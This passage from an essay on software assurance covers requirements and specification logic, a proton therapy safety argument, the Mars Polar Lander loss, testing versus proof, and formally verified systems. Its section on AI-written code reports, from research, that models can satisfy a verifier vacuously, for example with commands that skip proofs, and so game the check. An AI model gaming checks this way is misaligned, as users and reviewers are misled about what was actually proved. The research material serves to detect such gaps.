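| 4 | W ∧ S ⇒ R | If the world behaves as assumed and the machine as specified, the requirements hold. |
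| 5 | ∀v: (∃h,s: W) ⇒ [(∃s: S) ∧ (∀s: S ⇒ ∃h: W)] | Whatever the system may detect, if the assumptions allow it, the specification permits some response, and every response it permits is possible in the world. |
| 6 | ∀v: (∃s: S) ⇒ [(∃s: M ∧ P) ∧ (∀s: M ∧ P ⇒ S)] | Whenever the specification permits some response, the program has a response, and every response it can produce is one the specification permits. |

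Formula 1 expresses what the customer is paying for, and formulas 2 and 3 prevent it from holding vacuously. The contradictory staffing assumptions violate formula 2. A program that sounds the buzzer at 120 decibels violates formula 3, because the assumptions allow a silent chest, the system can detect it, and the program's response to it is impossible on the ward.

Formula 5 is stricter than formula 3 because every response the specification permits must be possible in the world, not just one. The paper explains why this is needed by joining a good specification with "or" to one that nobody can realise. For the monitor, this could be "either the buzzer sounds at 80 decibels until a nurse comes, or it sounds for one second at 120". The first option meets the requirement, and the second can't happen on the ward, so W ∧ S ⇒ R still holds. But the seller may choose the second option, build a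 buzzer that reaches 120 decibels in the workshop, and show that it meets the specification, without making the patient any safer.

The paper uses a numerical counterexample to show that an earlier model of David Parnas and his colleagues lacked this protection. As van Lamsweerde describes that model, a requirement relates quantities that the system monitors to quantities that it controls, a specification relates the software's inputs to its outputs, and a separate relation records the limits set by nature. A simplified example of the same kind has one monitored number, m, and one controlled number, c:

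- Nature allows only negative values of m and positive values of c.
- The requirement is c = −m.
- The sensor passes m to the software unchanged, and the output device passes the software's result to c unchanged.
- The software copies its input to its output, which makes c = m.

The software is missing the minus sign. When m is −3, the required value is 3, but the software produces −3, which nature doesn't allow. No values satisfy both nature's limits and the software, so it is vacuously true that all such values meet the requirement. The requirement is also feasible, because c = 3 was available. The software would pass a test that checks only those two things, but it fails formula 3.

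### What the buyer and the seller each have to show

The work is divided between buyer and seller at the specification. The buyer has to establish formulas 2, 4 and 5, which concern the assumptions, the requirements and the specification. The seller has to establish formula 6, and for that she needs the specification and a description of her own platform. She does not need to know anything about hearts or nurses. Within a single firm, the "buyer" may be the team that wrote the specification and the "seller" the team that programs from it.

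Together, these four formulas establish formulas 1 and 3 for the customer. The 2000 paper derives formula 1 from formulas 5 and 6, and formula 3 from formulas 4, 5 and 6, but it appears to have swapped the two. Formula 1 also needs formula 4, because formulas 5 and 6 don't mention R and so can't establish that any particular requirement holds. Formula 3 follows from formulas 5 and 6 alone.

*Formula 1 follows from formulas 4, 5 and 6.* In any course of events where W, M and P all hold, the assumptions allow what the system detects, so by formula 5 the specification permits some response to it. By formula 6, the specification then permits every response the program can produce, so S also holds. Since W and S both hold, R holds by formula 4.

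*Formula 3 follows from 5 and 6.* Suppose the system detects something that the assumptions allow. By formula 5, the specification permits some response. By formula 6, the program then has a response that the specification permits. By the second half of formula 5, that response is possible in the world, so W, M and P all hold in some course of events.

The first derivation needs formula 5 because formula 6 binds the seller only where the specification can be met. If the buyer specifies something impossible for a certain pattern of chest sounds, the seller's program may do anything for that pattern. Buyers would be wise to ask sellers to report such cases, since a programmer may be the first to notice one.

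All six formulas can hold even if the assumptions rule out the emergency that the monitor is meant to detect. Suppose one assumption is that an air pump beside the bed always keeps the sound at the microphone above the threshold. This is consistent with the assumption that the sound drops when a heart stops, but only if no heart ever stops, which makes the requirement trivially true. One check is to look for a course of events that fits the assumptions and the specification and in which a heart stops. Another is to delete the specification and try the proof again. If the requirement still follows from the assumptions alone, either the ward doesn't need a monitor or something is wrong with the assumptions.

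### A written argument for a proton therapy centre

Few projects write their documents in formal logic, but developers can set out the same reasoning in ordinary language, as a *satisfaction argument*. It states a requirement, lists the specification and assumptions meant to ensure it, and explains step by step why they do. *Building Dependability Arguments for Software Intensive Systems* (Seater, 2009) presents a semi-formal version, which Seater developed at MIT and tried on the Burr Proton Therapy Center at Massachusetts General Hospital, which treats cancer patients with a proton beam.

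One of his arguments was about the danger of giving a patient another patient's dose. The requirement was that if the therapist instructs the beam to fire and sees no error message, the patient under the nozzle receives the dose stored in the database for that patient. In outline, the therapist selects a name on a screen, the interface sends the matching identity number over a network, and a program called the treatment manager looks up the dose for that number and sets the equipment.

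Seater began with the requirement, which relates a person to a dose of radiation, and rewrote it one step at a time until it referred only to components nearer the software. Each step was valid only if some component behaved in a certain way, so he recorded that behaviour as an assumption. He then translated each assumption from symbols into a statement that someone who knew the component could check.

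| Component | Assumption, abridged | What a closer look revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist | The name selected is that of the patient under the nozzle | Several patients under treatment may have similar names |
| Interface | It holds an accurate copy of the patient list and sends the number for the selected name | The therapist could override treatment data from the database |
| Network | Messages reach the right destination unaltered | It worked through shared variables, not by sending messages to a destination |
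| Treatment manager | It looks up the dose for that number and sets the equipment accordingly | It stored the number in three places, which later changes could put out of step |
| Database | It stays unchanged during treatment and returns what it holds | Text typed into a comment field could alter prescriptions |
| Beam equipment | The settings produce exactly the stored dose | The dose is correct only within a margin of error |

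To check that the assumptions together imply the requirement, Seater wrote them in Alloy, a language whose tool searches for counterexamples. It found none. The argument was valid, but the table shows that some of its assumptions were false. The override broke the argument only if somebody used it. The network was more worrying, because nobody could establish whether it guaranteed timely delivery. Its software was proprietary, and the supplier no longer supported it. If a message carrying a patient's number arrived an hour late, the next patient might receive the previous patient's dose. Seater suggested labelling each message with its treatment session so that the receiving program could discard old messages.

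The assumption about the beam was false in a different way, since no machine delivers exactly the stored dose. Seater left the margin of error out of the model because it didn't affect which patient the dose was for. That is reasonable for that question, but the assumption is never strictly true, so the argument proves nothing about the size of any real dose. A full argument would set a limit on the difference between the prescribed and delivered doses, and show that the errors from each step can't add up to more than that limit.

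Seater was most concerned about the therapist's choice from the list. Suppose two men called Fred Smith are both under treatment, but somebody has wrongly marked one as inactive. The therapist sees only one Fred Smith, has no reason to check the address, and selects that entry for both men. Every program then works correctly but uses the wrong number for the man marked inactive. Seater suggested safeguards including a warning when names are similar and an automatic scan of the patient's identity tag.

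He also listed true but undocumented assumptions. These matter when a system changes. The last time the centre added a treatment room, the change interfered with the emergency stop button's ability to halt the beam. The centre was planning more rooms and a new way of firing the beam.

Seater was testing his own method, and he didn't compare it with an ordinary review by equally careful people. He found some of the weaknesses just by describing how the system worked, and thought that much of the gain in safety came from building the argument rather than from its results. But he also found it extremely difficult to construct a valid argument without a tool, so the checking is still useful.

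### Mars Polar Lander: a fact that didn't reach the specification

NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared on 3 December 1999 during its descent to Mars. Its design did not allow communication during the landing, so there were no flight data to show what had happened. A special review board investigated for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and published its findings in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board considered seven causes plausible. It found compelling evidence for one of them, that the descent engines shut down too early, but could not rule out the others without flight data.

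Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, explains that the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might overturn, so the software was meant to shut them down when the first leg made contact. But the sensors also tended to produce a false momentary signal earlier in the descent, when the legs unfolded. The software probably stored that signal and stopped the engines as soon as it began to use the sensor data, at a height of 40 metres. The lander would then have hit the surface at 22 metres per second.

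Engineers knew about the false signal. Dr. Dobb's reports that the software was supposed to ignore such signals, but the requirement didn't specifically describe them, and the designers didn't properly account for them. According to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), neither the software requirements specification nor the test plans called for verifying that the software was immune to transient signals.

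The requirement was that the engines run until a leg touches the ground and then stop within 50 milliseconds. The designers' specification was roughly that the engines stop once a sensor has signalled and the sensor data are in use. Meeting this specification satisfies the requirement only if we assume that a sensor never signals unless its leg has touched the ground. The landing logic at Warsaw also relied on an assumption that turned out to be false, but in this case the engineers already had the fact that refuted it. If they had written out the argument and shown it to the people who knew the sensors, somebody would probably have objected to the assumption.

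"Ignore false signals" is not a usable specification, so the software's failure to ignore them can't be put down to the implementation. Whether a signal is false depends on whether the leg has touched the ground, and the software can detect only the signal. A specification in terms of shared phenomena might be "disregard every touchdown signal received before the sensor data come into use at 40 metres", which a programmer can implement and a tester can test. The proof then needs the assumption that no false signal occurs below 40 metres, which the engineers could have tested by experiment. That assumption would not hold for a sensor that had failed and was signalling continuously, so the specification would need a further rule for that case.

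### Choosing between a review, a model checker and a proof

A written argument and a few good reviewers are enough for the heart monitor, whose proof has five steps. This method takes the least effort, and it can handle statements about people that would be awkward to formalise. Reviewers can make it more thorough by using what van Lamsweerde calls obstacle analysis. They take each statement in the argument, suppose that it is false, and work out what circumstances would make it so. In the earlier handbrake example, this would lead them to the air conditioning, and the designers could then exclude that case or use another signal, such as a button.

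Reviewers are less reliable when many events can occur in many orders. A model checker is a program that takes a formal description and searches the behaviours it allows to find one that violates a requirement. If somebody had left "and stays there" out of the assumption about chest sounds, a model checker could produce a sequence in which noises keep restarting the count and the buzzer stays silent. A reviewer might miss this sequence, but once she sees it she can easily judge whether it could happen on the ward.

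The search usually has limits. Seater's Alloy check covered every case with up to six objects of each basic kind, such as names and identity numbers. That is enough to expose a confusion between two patients, but it doesn't rule out an error that needs seven objects of one kind. The check also covered only what the model could express. The model required the interface to always send exactly one identity number, so it couldn't represent a therapist who can't find her patient on the list.

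A general proof covers every case, however many patients there are, but it takes more expert time than a search, and somebody has to repair it whenever the documents change. It is most likely to be worthwhile when an error could kill people, the specification is fairly stable, and there are too many cases to search. A proof checked by a computer also depends on the proof checker being sound.

There are few published figures for how much effort this work takes. Seater's study took about two person-months, including hospital staff's time. About three of the eight weeks went on translating code and other material by hand, which he said newer tools had since made unnecessary, and one week went on learning how the centre worked. He estimated a month for each of the centre's other high-priority hazards, or about a year in all. He called this a bit high, but a fraction of the cost of building and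 testing the system, and he thought lighter methods would be justified for less critical systems.

These choices need not apply to the whole system. A sensible order is to write the argument in ordinary language for every critical requirement, and then formalise the parts where timing or the number of combinations makes the argument too hard for reviewers to check. For the heart monitor, that might mean formalising only the rule for restarting the count.

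### Checking that the formal text means what people meant

A tool can establish that one formula follows from others, but not that the formulas match what the ward had in mind. Suppose an engineer formalises the monitor's requirement as "for every time t at which a heart stops, there is a time u, no later than t + 20 seconds, at which a nurse notices the buzzer". A nurse who noticed the buzzer an hour before the heart stopped would satisfy this formula, so the engineer must also require that u is no earlier than t.

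With that correction, the proof may fail. Suppose the engineer has also changed "the sound drops below the threshold within 2 seconds" to "the sound is below the threshold from 2 seconds after the heart stops". The two differ when the microphone has slipped off. The sound is already low, the buzzer is already sounding, and a nurse has noticed it and decided that the patient is fine. If his heart stops ten minutes later, nothing new alerts her. The word "drops" had excluded this case without anybody noticing, because a sound that is already low can't drop. The ward has to decide what it wants when a microphone comes loose, and the developers may need a new requirement.

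Examples are a good way to find such differences. Ward staff can describe some nights on which the monitor did what it should and some on which it didn't, and the engineer can check that the formal text allows the first and rules out the second. For the therapy centre's software, Seater used the tool to look for examples of correct behaviour as well as incorrect behaviour. If the tool can't find any correct behaviour, the formal description is probably too restrictive, and the absence of incorrect behaviour means little.

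It also helps if someone other than the author translates the formulas back into ordinary language. In Seater's model, the assumption about the therapist was a single equation setting the name selected on the screen equal to the name of the patient under the nozzle. Translated back, it became five claims: there is one patient on the table, the therapist makes one selection, the selection matches the patient, the patient has at least one entry in the list, and the patient has no more than one. Somebody still has to know how therapists find out a patient's name. Seater points out that asking "Is your name Fred Smith?" is not a reliable check, because many patients with Alzheimer's disease will answer yes to any question.

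## Showing that the implementation meets the specification

Once the heart monitor has a specification, engineers have to show that the device on the ward meets it. They can run the device and watch what happens, use a tool to search its program for known kinds of error, or prove that the program behaves as specified. Each method can reveal faults that the others miss, but none can show that 5 seconds of silence is the right time to wait before sounding the buzzer.

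### Testing, static analysis and proof

Suppose the monitor keeps time with a 32-bit count of the milliseconds since startup. After almost 50 days, the count reaches its maximum and returns to zero. If a patient's heart stops around then, a carelessly written program could miscalculate the time since the last heartbeat and leave the buzzer off.

A week of *testing* would not reveal this, because tests cover only the runs that somebody tries. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, imagines a reviewer who objects that a program might fail only in runs longer than the tests. One possible reply is that some control programs repeat the same cycle without accumulating anything, so a long run reveals no more than a short one. This reply wouldn't work for the monitor, because its count accumulates. But tests have the advantage of using the real microphone, circuit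 board and compiled program, including any features that nobody thought to describe.

*Static analysis* examines a program's text without running it. A *sound* analyser takes every possible run into account, so if it finds no overflow, there is none, unless the analyser has a bug. But it searches only for general kinds of error, such as overflow or division by zero. It would flag the monitor's counter, but not a program that waits 10 seconds instead of 5, because waiting 10 seconds is not an error in itself. Sound analysers also raise false alarms, and a programmer who has rightly dismissed forty may dismiss the next alarm too quickly.

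A *formal proof* also covers every run, and it can establish properties specific to the monitor, such as the 5-second wait. It needs a specification in a formal language and a description of how the computer behaves, and it is reliable only to the extent that the description is accurate. If the description includes a timer that always counts correctly, the proof doesn't rule out failures caused by electrical interference resetting the real timer.

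| Fault | Tests on the device | Sound static analysis | Proof about the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program waits 10 seconds instead of the specified 5 | Reveal it | Misses it | Reveals it |
| The count returns to zero after 50 days | Reveal it only if somebody runs the device that long or presets the count | Reveals it | Reveals it, if the proof takes the size of the number into account |
| Interference resets the timer | Reveal it only near the equipment that causes it | Misses it | Misses it |
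| The specification itself calls for 10 seconds, which is too long | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it |

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) also lists runtime checks, which compare a program's behaviour with its specification every time somebody uses it. They cover the cases that actually occur, but they detect an error only after it has happened. They are therefore most useful when the device can respond safely. For example, a monitor that finds its clock running backwards could sound the buzzer.

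### What decides whether a test has passed

Testing a program requires a way to judge whether its results are correct, which engineers call a *test oracle*. The oracle might be a technician with a stopwatch and a copy of the specification for the heart monitor, or a file of expected payments for a payroll program.

Most oracles check results against the specification, and software can now generate such oracles automatically. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of tools that use the written software requirements (a specification, in Rushby's terms) to generate both the inputs for each test and the oracle that checks the outcome. The team tried the tools on the part of a small drone helicopter's software that detects failures and recovers from them.

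Tests derived from the specification are a good way to find places where the program departs from it. But if the specification contains the wrong number, as in the variant of the monitor that waited 10 seconds instead of 5, the test will too, so passing it is no evidence that the specification is right. An engineer can still find a gap in the specification while writing a test, before running it, if she can't work out what result to expect. Shankar and colleagues also analyse the requirements separately, with a model checker.

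Some oracles don't depend on a specification. Researchers tested C compilers by compiling randomly generated programs with several compilers, running the compiled programs, and investigating any compiler whose output differed from the rest. This works only if different compilers rarely make the same mistake. The researchers never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, but they acknowledged that they would have missed an error that all the compilers shared.

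### Combining tests with a proof

Developers of critical software may have both test results and a proof, and want to know how much confidence the two justify together. They can't treat the results and the proof as independent evidence, because both could depend on the same mistake in the specification.

Rushby examines this problem with a Bayesian belief net, a diagram in which arrows run from uncertain factors to others that depend on them, with a probability for each combination. In his example, the oracle and the system both depend on the specification, the test result depends on the oracle and the system, and the outcome of the proof depends on the system and the specification. He assumes, for illustration, that the specification has a 99 per cent chance of being correct. The oracle has a 95 per cent chance of being correct if the specification is correct, and a 2 per cent chance if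 it isn't. An incorrect system passes its tests 5 per cent of the time with a correct oracle and 30 per cent of the time with a bad one. A correct system fails its tests half the time with a bad oracle.

He then adds an assessment of the specification, such as an expert's opinion that it is testable. This isn't directly about the program, but it gives some reason to trust the oracle, and so the test results. To find out how much it contributes, Rushby uses a *confirmation measure* devised by the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim. For a claim C and evidence E, the measure is

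(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C))

where P(E | C) is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of getting it if the claim is false. The measure is 1 if the evidence could arise only when the claim is true, 0 if it is equally likely either way, and −1 if it could arise only when the claim is false. In his lectures, Rushby reports that adding the assessment raised the measure from 0.49 to 0.76.

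These figures are easier to interpret as ratios. If the measure is k, the evidence is (1 + k)/(1 − k) times as likely for a correct program as for an incorrect one. At 0.49 it is about 3 times as likely, and at 0.76 about 7 times.

Yet the probability that the program is correct, given the evidence, hardly changed. The two results are compatible. Suppose engineers were already 95 per cent sure that a program was correct. Evidence with a confirmation measure of 0.49 would raise their confidence to about 98.2 per cent, and a measure of 0.76 would raise it to about 99.3 per cent. The difference looks small because they were already so confident. Rushby prefers the confirmation measure partly because it separates what the evidence contributes from what people already believed.

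The figure of 0.76 depends on probabilities that Rushby chose for illustration, which is one reason not to read it as the probability that a program is correct. He uses such calculations for "what if" experiments and doesn't recommend them for most assurance cases. In one experiment, changing the proportion of successful tests had little effect on the estimated probability that the system was correct, and more on the estimated probability that the oracle was. In another, assessing the specification helped only if it made a large difference to the probability that the oracle was correct.

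In the 2015 version of the example, Rushby supposes that an incorrect specification would pass the assessment 20 per cent of the time. That seems too low if the assessment only checks whether the specification is testable. A wait of 10 seconds is as easy to test as a wait of 5, so the monitor's faulty specification would pass almost every time. Passing would show that engineers can apply the specification reliably, but not that it is correct.

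### DO-178C and its accident record

DO-178C, the aviation software guidelines, has 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and fewer where the possible harm is smaller. For some objectives, people independent of the developers must do the checking.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
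| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |

Level B has only two fewer objectives than level A, but twelve fewer require independence, so the main difference is in who does the checking. The large drop in the number of objectives comes between levels C and D. At level D, developers no longer have to produce the "low-level requirements", a detailed design document that comes between the specification and the program, so all the checks on it are dropped too.

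One group of objectives covers reviews of the software's "high-level requirements", which Rushby would call a specification. Reviewers must confirm that these agree with the requirements for the whole system, and that somebody could verify a program against them. This second objective is the evidence of testability in his belief net. The objectives concern only the specification and the implementation, so none of them requires checking whether an airline wants what the system does, or whether pilots will respond as its designers assumed.

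Rushby stated in 2017 that nobody had traced an aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development. The two 737 MAX accidents, which happened later, are consistent with this, since the NTSB's account does not suggest that the program departed from its specification, and the assumptions that failed were about pilots. But the accidents also show how limited the statement is, because 346 people died in aircraft whose software may have done what its specification required. Anyone who wants to rely on the record today would also have to check the other investigations since 2017.

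Even a perfect record would not show which of the 71 objectives matter. Rushby concedes that nobody has a good understanding of why the guidelines work. Committees chose the objectives, partly by revising earlier versions, and did not publish their reasons. Rushby also warns that the record may be a poor guide to more autonomous aircraft or to new methods of writing software. The record also depends on how investigators classify causes. If they find a mistake in a document titled "requirements", they may not count it as a software flaw, even if the document describes only what the software should do.

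### Bugs in formally verified software

A proof covers every run of a program. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested whether formally verified software is therefore free of bugs. It examined three research prototypes, all with proofs that a computer had checked. Each was a distributed system, which runs on several computers that exchange messages, here to keep copies of the same data. The rules by which the computers stay in agreement, called the protocol, are notoriously hard to program correctly.

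The researchers read the code, compared the systems with one another, and ran them under difficult but permissible conditions, such as a network that delivers a message twice. They found 16 bugs:

| System | Lines of code | Bugs in connecting code | Bugs in specifications | Bugs in verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 34,000 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 54,000 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 20,000 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

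None of the bugs was in a protocol, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking. They also sampled 555 bug reports from four unverified systems, three of them in wide use, and 12 of the reports described protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems do far more and have many more users. But finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied.

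Most of the bugs were in the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified program to the operating system, the network and the disk. The proofs assumed that this layer behaved in certain ways, and it didn't. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash at the wrong moment destroyed both. In another case, code generated from Verdi's verified program used up one part of the computer's memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the program's results but not how much memory it needed.

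It is debatable which of Rushby's claims these bugs violate. His claim about the implementation includes the words "given the assumptions", and the verified code may well have met its specification when those assumptions held. On this view, the fault lay in the false assumptions about networks, disks and memory. But a customer buys a whole server, including the connecting code the developers wrote themselves, so to her the implementation was faulty.

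The bugs in the specifications would have let faulty programs pass verification, though they did not make the current programs misbehave. IronFleet's servers recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this function by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification didn't mention repeated requests. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission and did not consider it a bug, and they added a comment to the code to make the limit clear. Either way, a customer told only that the program was "verified" could easily have assumed that the proof covered repeated requests.

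One of the tool bugs was more alarming. The program that managed IronFleet's verification could miss a message that the prover had crashed, and then report success. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible files. On an affected computer, any program would pass, even one containing a plainly false statement. The bug was outside the part of the tool that reasons about proofs. A simple defence is to occasionally give the tools a program known to be wrong and check that they reject it.

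The second case is CompCert, a compiler for the C language with a proof that its translation preserves what the program does. A compiler translates a programmer's text into instructions for a processor. Fonseca and colleagues cite the earlier study that compared compilers on random programs. It tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. Six of CompCert's bugs made it produce wrong instructions. One compiled program, for example, evaluated "−1 is less than 1" as false. All six were in the compiler's first stage, which the proof didn't cover. Two more came from the description of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number. The next program in the chain rejected numbers that were too big, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

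The middle stages of a compiler rearrange the program to run faster. The testers found bugs in these stages in every compiler they tested except CompCert, which they tested for about six years of processor time. Partly in response to their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the first stage. In both studies, most of the bugs were just outside the part that the proof covered. Testers can therefore concentrate on a few hundred lines of connecting code. Fonseca and colleagues built tools to do this, which can detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

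### Code and proofs written by AI models

Lahiri describes how developers increasingly ask an AI model for a program in ordinary language and accept the result with little or no review. The evidence that such a program works is usually a set of tests, so it depends on the oracle used to decide whether each test passes.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how badly an oracle can go wrong. The benchmark has 500 tasks from real software projects, and counts a model's solution as correct if it passes the task's tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. For example, a test might require an exact error message that the task description never mentions. The percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because bad tests are likely to be most common among the tasks that models fail.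 But even if all the other tasks were sound, about 16 per cent of the 500 would be faulty. OpenAI also has an interest in attributing its models' failures to bad tests. Still, these tests had been widely used to measure coding ability, and tests that a team writes in an afternoon probably get less scrutiny.

A language model can write a proof along with the program, and a separate tool can check the proof. The reader then has to trust the tool and the specification, but not the model. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the specifications in Dafny, 44 per cent of those in Verus, which works with the Rust language, and 27 per cent of those in Lean. Dafny's tools complete many proof steps automatically, while in Lean the author has to supply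 more of the proof. The sets of problems differed, so these figures aren't a fair comparison of the languages.

Progress has been fast on narrower tasks. Bursuc and colleagues report that the success rate on an older test of Dafny verification rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the test gives the model a program with its proof hints removed, and the model must restore enough of them for the verifier to accept the program. The model does not have to correct a faulty specification. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that models without special tools solved between 93 and 100 of 100 proof tasks drawn from larger software projects, though the evaluation covered only a fifth of the full benchmark.

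Whole projects are harder. *Vero* (2026) asks models to write both the code and the proofs for multi-module projects. The best combination of model and tools fully solved 27 of the 43 projects, and 10 were not fully solved by any combination. The collection leaves out programs that run several processes at once, which are among the hardest to get right.

A successful proof may also establish less than it appears to. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that writes verified solutions to programming-contest problems. On 100 problems of medium difficulty, it produced 52 verified programs. When the researchers ran these on the contests' tests, 6 passed, 44 exceeded the time limit and 2 ran out of memory. Part of the slowness may come from translating the programs into Python, a slow language, before testing. But the proofs could not have prevented it, since they covered only the programs' answers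 and not their running time.

The model may even satisfy the verifier without proving anything of interest. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) lists patterns to check for, including programs with no stated result to prove, stated results that are true of any program, and commands that make the verifier skip a proof. Dafny has these commands for legitimate reasons, such as describing a library that somebody else wrote. A reviewer can search for the commands automatically, and should do so before reading anything else.

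### Turning a request into a formal specification

A tool can't check a program against a request in ordinary language, because the request has no exact meaning. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) concludes that a formal specification has to come between the request and the program. A person or a model has to write that specification.

In Lahiri's example, a user asks for a program to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. She might want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed. A typical model writes a program for the first reading without asking. Both readings are easy to state formally, so a program could be proved correct against either one, but only the user knows which she meant.

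Specifications can also be too weak. In another of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong". But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification doesn't require the result to include the common elements. An automated test found the gap by changing correct outputs into incorrect ones and checking whether the specification still allowed them.

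Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, used a similar method to measure how well models write specifications. They gave six models a description and a working program for each of 164 small programming problems, and asked them to write a specification in Rocq, a formal language. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification allowed every correct example (about 756 per problem on average) and could not prove that it allowed any of 10 incorrect ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28 per cent of the problems, and the weakest, DeepSeek-V3.1, on about 1 per cent.

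These results don't show that models usually misunderstand what people want, because the most common failure was invalid Rocq. Even the model that was best at proofs could confirm all the correct examples for only 30 per cent of the specifications that human experts had written, so many good specifications must have failed for lack of a proof. The check against incorrect examples may have been too lenient, because the researchers attempted a proof only when a model had first judged that the specification allowed the example. The models also date from late 2025 or earlier.

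Other research involves the user directly. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output she wants. If she has requested a program that finds the common elements of two lists, it might ask whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If she says no, it discards the programs that keep repeats. Lahiri, who helped to develop TiCoder, reports a study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with it and 40 per cent without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems. TiCoder also asks questions only where the candidates' outputs differ, so if all the candidates are based on the same misreading of the request, the user never gets the question that would expose it.

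### Does the difficulty move to the other claims?

If models can write programs and prove them correct with little effort, the hard parts of assurance may be deciding what people want, checking the assumptions, and writing a specification that connects the two. Lahiri holds a version of this view and calls validating specifications the central bottleneck.

The evidence supports this claim for small, self-contained programs. Models now complete many proofs that such programs meet their specifications, and the contest programs show that a program can be proved to meet its specification and still be unusable. Bursuc and colleagues also found that adding a description in ordinary language to the formal specification did not significantly change how often the models succeeded. This suggests that the models worked mainly from the formal text. If so, a correct description may do little to make up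 for a faulty specification.

For larger systems the argument is premature, since even the best combination in *Vero* left 16 of 43 projects unfinished. Most software also has no formal specification, so its developers still rely on tests, and the audit of SWE-bench Verified shows that good tests are hard to write. The claim about the implementation also depends on more than the program's text. A proof about that text, however easy to produce, doesn't establish that a network delivers each message once or that interference won't disturb a timer.

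If proofs took little work to write, the other claims could also become easier to check. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that damages a program at random and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing something. The tool rediscovered the gap in IronFleet's specification, but it took an average of 8,015 attempts on one part of the program. This takes a lot of computing but very little human work. A model that writes proofs quickly could repair the proof after each change, so a failed verification would more often mean that the change violated the specification.

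Experience in aviation suggests that where developers checked their code rigorously, the difficulty already lay in the requirements and the specification, so it is perhaps wrong to say that the difficulty moves there when code becomes easier to produce. Easier production does increase the number of programs. A hospital that used to commission one program a year may now get one a week, and somebody has to decide what each one should do.

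### When one model writes the specification, the code and the tests

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified program can violate what its developers wanted only if it contains a mistake that a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, happens to hide. This should be rare if different people write the program and the specification.

Suppose a programmer misreads one request in twenty, and so does the person who writes the specification. If their mistakes are independent, both will misread the same request only one time in 400. When only one of them misreads it, the proof will fail. Now suppose one model reads the request once and writes both the program and the specification. It still misreads one request in twenty, but the program and the specification agree every time. If it also writes the tests, they agree too. In the example of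 the duplicates, the user wanted 1, 3, 4. She gets a program that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, a specification that requires one copy of each number, a valid proof and tests that all pass.

The proof and tests in this example would still catch a slip in the program, such as leaving out the last number in a list, but they can no longer reveal a misreading. This is hard to notice because the documents look the same as they would if three people had written them instead of one.

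Separate authors are only a partial remedy. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers work separately on the same problem and found that many of their errors coincided. Two AI models may share even more errors if they learned from much of the same text. So asking a second model to write the specification is likely to help, but probably by less than the figure of one in 400 suggests. The benchmarks described above don't measure how much it helps, because they score a model's code, proofs or specifications, not how often two models misread something in the same way.

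The most useful independent source is somebody who knows what the system is for. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that people who didn't write a specification write the tests for it. These people don't need to be able to read formal languages. A nurse who can't judge a specification in Dafny can still give examples of nights on which the buzzer should or shouldn't sound. If she gives them before she sees what the model wrote, her examples can reveal a misreading that the model's own tests would share.

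## Combining the four claims into one judgement about the system

Someone at the hospital has to decide whether to put the heart monitor into use. By then she may have interview records, timed trials with nurses, a five-step proof, test results and a table of hazards, all produced by different people for different reasons. An assurance case arranges this material under a single top claim, so she can see what each item is meant to support and how the argument would weaken if that item turned out to be worthless.

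### An assurance case for the heart monitor

The top claim is that the monitor does what the ward wants. The four claims come directly beneath it, and each rests on narrower claims or on evidence:

- The requirements match the ward's intent.
  - Every group that works with the monitor agrees with the ordinary requirements. (Evidence: interview records.)
  - The critical requirements deal with every hazard on the list. (Evidence: a table matching hazards to requirements.)
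  - The hazards on the list are all the hazards. (Evidence: the record of the hazard study and of who took part.)
- The assumptions match the world.
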